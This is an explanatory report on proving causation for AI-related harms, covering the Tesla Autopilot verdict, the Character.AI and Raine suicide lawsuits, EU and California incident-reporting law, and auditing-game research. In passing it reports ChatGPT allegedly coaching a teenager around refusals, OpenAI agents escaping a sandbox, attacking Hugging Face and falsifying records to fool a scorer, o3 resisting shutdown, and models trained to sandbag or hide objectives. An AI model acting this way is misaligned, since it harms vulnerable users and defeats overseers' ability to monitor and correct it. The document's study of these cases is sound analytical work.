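In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owes only its own share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, but all of the punitive damages, which punish the company. The table combines information from Tesla's motion with the amounts in Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

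| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory, for Benavides' death | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensatory, for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million |

Autoblog also notes that Tesla reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

The jury set the percentages by judging how badly each party had behaved and how closely that behaviour was connected to the harm. The percentages don't measure how much of the crash each party caused. If McGee would have stopped had he been watching, and a safer design would also have prevented the crash, then his inattention and the design were each necessary for all of the harm. The jury had to divide a joint effect, as Shapley's rule does for two changes to a chatbot, but it had no formula, and another jury could reasonably have chosen different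 numbers.

Those numbers can determine whether anyone gets paid. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's share reduced what Tesla owed them but did not defeat their claim.

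The fault percentages also affect the dispute over punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages left after the reduction for McGee's fault, a cap of about $128 million. If the cap were based on the unreduced total, it would be about $387 million, and the $200 million award would stand.

Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to reverse the judgment or at least apply the cap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's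 *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### A verdict without a mechanism

Nobody at the trial had to establish why the car failed to react to what it had detected. Tesla says the emergency braking worked as designed because the Tahoe was outside the car's lane. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. The plaintiffs called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms run them. The verdict is compatible with all three explanations, but an engineer would need to know which is right because each calls for a different repair.

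The verdict also does not show which defect the jury found. The judge presented four theories: the lack of a limit on which roads Autopilot could be used on, weak monitoring of the driver, the failure to brake or warn, and inadequate warnings about Autopilot. Tesla argues that, because the jurors did not specify which theory persuaded them, it deserves a new trial if the evidence for even one was insufficient. The first, second and fourth theories do not depend on how the car's neural networks work. Under the first, for example, the defect was that Autopilot could be used on Card Sound Road, regardless of why the car failed to respond to the Tahoe.

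Florida law sometimes lets jurors presume a defect, so a plaintiff has even less to prove. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a state appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. The presumption helps injured people, who rarely have the means to find the fault, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next failure.

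### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. For months he had been talking to characters on Character.AI, a service on which a language model plays fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company designed the characters to seem like real people and to keep children attached to them, failed to check users' ages, and let characters hold sexual conversations with her son. She also alleged that just before his death, a character urged him to come home to it.

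Character Technologies argued mainly that the characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment, and that its app was a service rather than a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the model's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the characters expressed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

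A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide causation in her case.

In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom quoted the ruling for the rule that a plaintiff who knew a product's risks can't blame the harm on a missing warning. When a child has used a chatbot, the two sides could dispute whether the child's knowledge or the parents' should count. A 14-year-old may know that a character is artificial, and have read the notice saying so, without understanding how attached to it he could become.

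### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They blame the design of GPT-4o, which they say stored what he confided, agreed with him too readily and imitated a friend to keep him talking. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing, and that its automated systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

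In an amended complaint that October, they also alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide, telling the model to continue such conversations instead of refusing. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew can't explain Adam's death, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused the death. Its answer had three main parts:

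- *Misuse.* Adam got around the safeguards, and ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.
- *Prior illness.* He had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.
- *Terms of use.* OpenAI forbids minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbids anyone to use it for self-harm.

Misuse is a complete defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested he could get around a refusal by saying the request was for a story. The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm also suggests that OpenAI expected some people to try. Even if misuse fails as a complete defence, it could still reduce an award, because California lets a jury subtract the victim's share of the fault.

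Many American courts have treated suicide as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions where, for example, the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. Adam's prior illness makes it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT. But it also put him among the users for whom a bad reply was most dangerous, and under a long-standing rule, a victim's unusual vulnerability doesn't excuse the defendant. His illness therefore doesn't settle whether he would have died without ChatGPT's replies.

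The case appears to have produced no verdict by early December 2026, and plaintiffs are still filing similar suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a suit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

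### Why plaintiffs plead design and warnings

The two sides in these cases point to different layers.

| Case | Plaintiffs blame | Defendant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides | Scaffold (weak monitoring and no limit on roads) and deployment context (a road unsuited to Autopilot) | User input (McGee's foot on the accelerator) and his inattention |
| Garcia | Fine-tuning (characters that seem human) and scaffold (no proper age checks) | The output is protected speech, and the app is not a product |
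| Raine | Fine-tuning (agreeableness and relaxed rules) and scaffold (memory, and flags that stopped nothing) | User input (workarounds and forbidden use) and prior illness |

Nobody based a case on particular training examples. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had trained its model on data known to contain toxic and sexual material, but that complaint concerns the company's choice of data, not any one document. One practical reason is that a single document will usually fail the but-for test, and a plaintiff would need the company's training data and a reliable attribution method even to find it.

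The law also gives plaintiffs reasons to base their claims on design. The risk-utility test requires a reasonable alternative design, and a lawyer can easily describe one, such as a car that won't run Autopilot on a rural road or a chatbot that ends a conversation after repeated signs of danger. It is much harder to describe an alternative set of training data and show that it would have produced a safer model. After Conway's ruling, a claim about age checks is also less risky than a claim about what a character said, which invites a free-speech defence.

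This can make a layer look more important in court than it was in causing the harm. A missing age check, for example, is easy to prove and understand, and it is the better claim for a child's parents. But if the chatbot would have said the same things to a vulnerable adult, its training deserves more attention from the developer than the age check does.

### When a doubled risk means "more likely than not"

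A person who became ill after taking a drug often can't show directly that the drug was responsible. Lawyers may then use statistics about many people to argue that person's case. If 10 per 100,000 people develop an illness without the drug and 25 per 100,000 develop it with the drug, the relative risk is 2.5. The usual formula then gives a 60% chance that an ill person who took the drug would not have become ill without it (the probability of necessity). A relative risk above 2 puts that chance above one half, which meets the legal standard.

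In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. It required the plaintiffs to offer evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and they had none. The threshold gives judges a consistent way to turn group statistics into a decision about one person, but there are serious objections to it.

An average relative risk can hide a much higher risk in a vulnerable group. Suppose a chatbot's users would suffer 100 harms without a certain feature, 17 of them among people with severe depression. If the feature quadruples the risk for those people and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the total rises to 151. The relative risk across all users is about 1.5, so every claim judged by that average would fail. Yet for a harmed user with severe depression, there is a 75% chance that the harm would not have happened without the feature.

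The calculation also does not account for timing. If an illness strikes 10 people a year in some group, and an exposure brings every case forward by up to two years, the group will have 120 cases over the first 10 years instead of 100, a relative risk of 1.2. The formula gives a 17% chance that the exposure caused any one case, although it brought forward every case. This matters in suicide cases because a chatbot that hastens a death has contributed to it, even if the person might have died later anyway.

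Studies of chatbot users can also be confounded. Lonely and depressed people may talk to chatbots more, so a study could find a doubled risk even if chatbots did no harm. Finally, the threshold can produce unfair totals. A company whose product raised a risk by 90% would pay nothing, though it caused 47% of the harms among its users. If the product raised the risk by 110%, the company would pay for all of them, though it caused only 52%.

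### Resampling as evidence of a doubled risk

Resampling could give a court much better numbers for part of the causal chain. In a case like Raine, an expert could take the recorded conversation up to a dangerous reply and run the same model from that point many times, with and without its memory of earlier chats. If the model gave a dangerous reply in 40 of 100 runs with memory and 10 of 100 without, memory would have quadrupled the rate, and the usual formula would give a 75% chance that the dangerous reply would not have occurred without it. Unlike a study of users, this test avoids confounding and concerns one particular conversation.

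The expert would need more than 100 runs of each kind to be confident. With those counts, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.1 to 7.5, so the lower end is barely above the threshold. The expert would also need the exact model, prompt and stored memories from that day, which only the company has. A court can order the company to produce them if they still exist.

The plaintiff also has to show that the reply contributed to the death. Rerunning the chatbot can test what it would have written without memory, but no similar test can show what the person would have done without the reply. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the reply would not have occurred without memory, and a 60% chance that the death would not have occurred without the reply. If the two are independent, the chance that the death would not have occurred without memory's effect on that reply is 0.75 × 0.6,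 or 45%. A jury that considered each step separately would find both more likely than not, and could hold the company liable even though the combined probability is below 50%. However, testing one reply may understate the effect of memory, which could have shaped hundreds of others over several months.

The Tesla case has the same division. An engineer could extend the software's emergency braking to objects outside the lane, run it on the recovered data, and check whether the car would have stopped. That test could not show whether McGee would have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable.

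To assess the human step, courts will mostly have to rely on the person's own messages, medical records and the testimony of people who knew them. A randomised experiment on users could in principle measure this step, but no company could ethically assign people to a version that it suspected of causing suicides. ChatGPT has far more users than such an experiment would need. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 170,000 people in each of two groups for a year.

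## Rules for proving and reporting causes that are hard to trace

The company that runs a chatbot usually holds nearly all the evidence about why the chatbot gave a harmful reply, but even the company may not know the reason. To address this, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when proving it would be too difficult, and the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report and investigate serious incidents. California also has a reporting law, and OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of both reporting laws.

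### Software as a product

The revised directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and the software's manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If a product can keep learning after its release, the court must consider the effects of that learning.

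Whether the directive covers bad advice is less certain. Its recitals, which explain the articles, exclude information itself from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's producer could argue that its replies are also information. The injured person could answer that her complaint is about the software that generated the advice, much as Judge Conway distinguished Character.AI's design from its characters' ideas.

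### The pharmacy customer's claim

Suppose the pharmacy launches its chatbot in January 2027, in a country that has adopted the directive. The customer who takes warfarin follows its advice to take ibuprofen and suffers serious bleeding. She can sue the pharmacy, which put its name on the chatbot. She can also sue the developer of the underlying model if that component made the chatbot defective.

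If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. Screenshots and hospital records might be enough. She could then ask for the full log, the system prompt and the documents about the ten-message limit. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential.

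The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a company may have to compile or classify its evidence so that others can understand it. Running the model 200 more times from her conversation would go further by creating new evidence, which the directive does not clearly require.

The directive then allows several presumptions.

| The court presumes | If | In the pharmacy case |
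|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The pharmacy refuses to hand over the log |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The chatbot breaks a rule for medical software |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Doubtful, since a fluent wrong answer may not look like a malfunction |
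| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Bleeding is a typical result of taking ibuprofen with warfarin |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely | Experts cannot explain the reply, but the log makes a defect likely |

The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult could matter most for learned systems. In Germany, for example, a civil judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts a fact as "likely" can decide the case. The customer would need to show only that the chatbot was probably less safe than she was entitled to expect and that this probably harmed her, without having to show whether fine-tuning, the prompt or the message limit produced the reply.

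The EU's Court of Justice had already eased such proof in 2015. According to the legal publisher Chambers, it ruled that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Similar reasoning could apply to chatbots, because resampling can show that a version gives dangerous answers unusually often, and everyone who uses that version is exposed to the same learned policy.

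### How the producer could rebut the presumptions

The pharmacy may rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could dispute the link between the advice and the bleeding with evidence that the customer had started taking ibuprofen before she asked.

It could also rerun her conversation. Suppose the chatbot recommends ibuprofen in 60 of 100 runs with the ten-message limit and in 58 of 100 without it. This suggests that the limit made little difference, but it also shows that the chatbot often recommends ibuprofen even when it has the message about warfarin. The pharmacy is still liable if the cause is the model's training rather than the scaffold, because it is liable for the whole product, including components that it chose to build in.

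The layer matters much more to the model's developer. A component's manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If dangerous replies fell from 60 in 100 to 2 in 100 once the message limit was removed, the developer could argue that the defect was due to the pharmacy's scaffold.

A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence looks weak here because testing can reveal that the model recommends ibuprofen, even if nobody can explain why it does. The defence would be stronger for behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, as in some of the models trained on insecure code.

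A court may reduce the customer's award for her own fault, but not for a third party's conduct. Under this rule, McGee's share of the fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the two bystanders. Terms of use can't exclude liability either.

### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

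A person generally can't sue a company under a directive that their country has not adopted. An Austrian claimant would have to rely on the old law until the new one passed, although courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The new national laws may also differ. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which might make the presumption easier to obtain, although the directive does not expressly allow such wording.

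The European Commission also proposed a law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts instead presume a link between a product's defect and the damage. Someone who sues a company for using an AI system carelessly, rather than for making a defective one, must therefore rely on national rules to connect the carelessness to the output.

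### Reporting under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring. The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

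The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough. Reporting also has final deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
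| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These thresholds are sensibly low. A company can't finish a retraining experiment in 15 days, and if it had to prove the cause before reporting, authorities might not learn of the danger until it had spread. The company may file an incomplete report and add the rest later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

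Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. The rule mentions only investigations, so it is unclear whether it would cover an urgent repair such as OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's prompt during the flattery episode.

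A company can easily repair a live AI system and still investigate what went wrong. It can save the model, prompt, scaffold and logs before the repair, then experiment on a copy. Article 73 does not expressly require the company to make that copy.

Most of this has little effect yet. Article 73 has a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules that define them apply. The European Commission took comments on draft guidance until November 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version.

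Another duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal.

### The root cause analysis in the code of practice

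The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet this duty. Companies that sign it agree to include a root cause analysis in their reports. The analysis describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

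The code prescribes no method for finding those factors, so a company could use the five whys, CAST, resampling or a reading of the chain of thought. This flexibility is reasonable because the best method depends on the incident, but the code also sets no standard of evidence. A company that had tested its explanation hundreds of times and one that had only found its explanation plausible could both submit a "root cause analysis". The code would be more useful if it called for companies to list the other explanations they had considered, what they had changed to test each one, and how often the harmful behavior occurred before and after each change.

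Its timetable does leave room for correction. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of Claude's attacks after 41 days, so a reporting system that accepted only an initial report would have recorded the wrong cause.

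### Hugging Face and the reporting thresholds

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It is unclear whether the AI Act required this. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working, so the incident would be reportable only if it harmed property or breached fundamental rights, perhaps because the agents took private data. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That could cover OpenAI's research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale.

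OpenAI separately filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission did not say when it received the report or which article the report came under. Hennis also notes that, under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

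California's threshold is higher. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the largest models to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Critical safety incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known injuries |
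| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a state emergency official said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". This is clearly right for the first three kinds. For deception, the statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests that the exclusion covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

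The official also spoke before METR reported that agents had falsified some records and intended to fool a scorer. Those falsifications were minor, so they may still not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the question was worth reconsidering.

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the incident, California would have learned little about the cause. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require developers to analyse the root cause or preserve the model and its logs. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

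### Independent investigation and preserved evidence

GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigations of serious enough cases and specify which data developers must preserve. It also proposes improving ways to trace agents to their developers, following up on repairs, and sharing lessons across the industry.

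The Hugging Face case supports the proposals on near misses and preservation. OpenAI had erased the agents' earlier message board before the attack, and its researchers later lost access to the research model. If a duty to preserve evidence had begun only after a serious incident, it would not have protected the message board, though it might have preserved the model.

Liability law makes it more urgent to preserve logs. Under the Product Liability Directive, a person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right usually expires 10 years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Some AI companies have kept conversations for 30 days or less. The directive sets no period for keeping logs, and it is unclear whether a company that deleted its logs before anyone complained has failed to disclose evidence "at its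 disposal".

The main objections concern cost, secrecy and incentives.

OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring during training and evaluation, while acknowledging that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect established companies by burdening smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This objection is stronger against constant monitoring than against preserving evidence, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes. SB 53 also covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, which few small companies can afford.

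Secrecy is a harder problem because logs can contain users' private conversations, trade secrets and working instructions for an attack, and a stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen. Rather than requiring companies to keep everything for ten years, a better rule would start from Ezell and colleagues' proposal to keep full logs for an initial period. It would also require companies to preserve those logs and the model as soon as staff notice an incident or near miss. Investigators could examine the material under confidentiality and publish only what other developers need to know.

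A stricter duty could also discourage companies from looking for causes, because a thorough investigation may produce a document that a claimant later uses against them. GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection should not cover the original logs, because injured people need them as evidence. The American rule that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits offers a partial model.

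California may move closer to GovAI's position. In November the Governor of California announced recommendations for broader incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the state has not yet made them law. California's choices could matter elsewhere, because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

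## Which findings would survive scientific and legal scrutiny

The EU's code of practice doesn't specify what counts as good evidence of a root cause. Scientists and American judges have standards for causal claims, and the two largely overlap. Some findings about AI systems would meet both, but several of the best-known ones would fail, often because the company involved has published too little for anyone to check.

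### Five scientific tests

A scientist would want five things before accepting that something caused an AI system's behaviour:

- *A stated rival.* The investigators name another plausible explanation and run a test that could favour it.
- *A controlled comparison.* They change the suspected cause and hold everything else fixed.
- *Replication.* Other people get the same result.
- *A known error rate.* Somebody has measured how often the method blames the wrong cause or misses the right one.
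- *Validity outside the experiment.* The result holds for the system and setting in which the harm happened.

The table checks seven claims for a rival, a comparison and a replication.

| Claim | Rival tested? | Controlled comparison? | Repeated by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unexplained insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the teaching control failed in a smaller model |
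| Conflicting instructions led o3 to resist shutdown | Yes | Yes | Partly, since results vary with the wording |
| Evidence that its targets were real did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, by AISI on a different incident |
| Good examples of AI behaviour in training reduce misbehaviour | Partly | Yes, though mostly with single training runs | Yes, on other models |
| Three lines in a prompt led Grok to post antisemitic replies | Not in public | Yes, but xAI published no rates | No |
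| Science fiction taught Claude to blackmail | Partly | No | No |
| Rewards for cheating led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face | No | Only in another company's model | No |

The claims about Grok, science fiction and Hugging Face may still be true, but nobody has published an experiment on the systems involved that could have proved them wrong.

Even the well-supported claims hold only for particular models and prompts, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave an automated auditor real deployment materials, such as system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In tests for reward hacking, its score for realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring for that behaviour. The researchers also studied sycophancy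 and compliance with harmful instructions. They warn that an automated audit's results can depend on the context the auditor receives, so an investigator should report that context.

### Error rates from models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how often investigators are wrong only if someone knows the right answer. They arrange this with an auditing game, in which a red team trains a hidden fault into a model and other teams try to find it.

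Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Its red team trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to admit it. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, stresses that success relied heavily on samples of that data and that the team without it failed. That team also lacked the model's weights, so we can't tell which kind of access mattered more.

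Four teams are too few to give a useful error rate. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The game also didn't include a model with nothing to find, so it could not measure false alarms.

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A second agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third, a red-teaming agent, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious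 conversations it produced. Anthropic developed the first agent on the same game it used for testing, so even 42% may be too high for a new case.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added control models. A red team at AISI trained two models to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password, and prepared three controls that were not trained to underperform. The auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three controls, partly because the red team had also trained in harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly.

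Training on a single correct example restored full performance in both models that had been holding back. But it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been, so the success of a remedy was again weak evidence of what had been wrong. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from one team of auditors.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

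| Tools | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Honesty steering made results worse partly because steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

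The two agent studies produced conflicting results on interpretability. Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning its game, while Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best prompting tools beat every interpretability tool. The agents in the Sheshadri study had no training data to search, and they examined different target models. A method's error rate on one set of planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on another.

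These figures also overstate the investigators' accuracy. An agent in AuditBench succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, but a court needs one answer. If only one of the ten was right and the agent had to pick one at random, a 58% success rate would fall to 5.8%.

The planted answers are not fully reliable either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models. Only 7 met the criteria fixed in advance, which required a model to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an untrained model did. An auditor who doesn't find a documented behaviour may be right, because the model may not have it.

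A bigger limitation is that these games test whether investigators can find what is wrong with a model, while a court wants to know why a harm happened. Research on failures in teams of AI agents comes closer to the court's question. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares methods that use a log to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. All of them identify the agent much more accurately than the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that experts may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, because they make different assumptions about what the agents should have done. Some failures may therefore have no single right answer for judging a method's accuracy.

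False alarms are especially damaging when a harm has several possible causes. Suppose exactly one of the six layers caused a harm, and a method flags that layer 90% of the time and each of the other five 10% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 correct layers and 0.5 incorrect ones, so a flagged layer is the cause about 64% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, that falls to 47%, which is below the civil standard of "more likely than not". Nobody appears to have measured these rates for any method that traces a harm to a layer.

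### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

A party in an American federal court who wants an expert to explain a chatbot's harmful reply has to satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Since an amendment in 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the party must show four things to be more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
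3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges often assess reliability using the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Bendectin case that later produced the doubled-risk threshold. They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The Court later extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts. State courts have their own rules, and California, where Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, still requires general acceptance for new scientific techniques.

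Resampling does well on testability because the other side can repeat the runs if it has the model. Its sampling error is also easy to calculate. If 40 of 100 runs give a dangerous reply, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. But nobody has measured how often an edit misleads investigators by making the record look artificial, and there is no accepted standard for how many runs to make or which edits to compare.

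Courts also generally require an experiment meant to re-create an event to use substantially similar conditions. An experiment with the exact model, prompt and stored memories should meet this requirement, but one with a later version of the model might not. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the analytical gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who retrained a small model and then testified about a leading commercial one would face that objection.

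### Proposed Rule 707

Investigators now use AI to investigate AI, as METR did with the Hugging Face records. If an expert witness relies on such output, Rule 702 already applies to the expert's opinion. A proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert.

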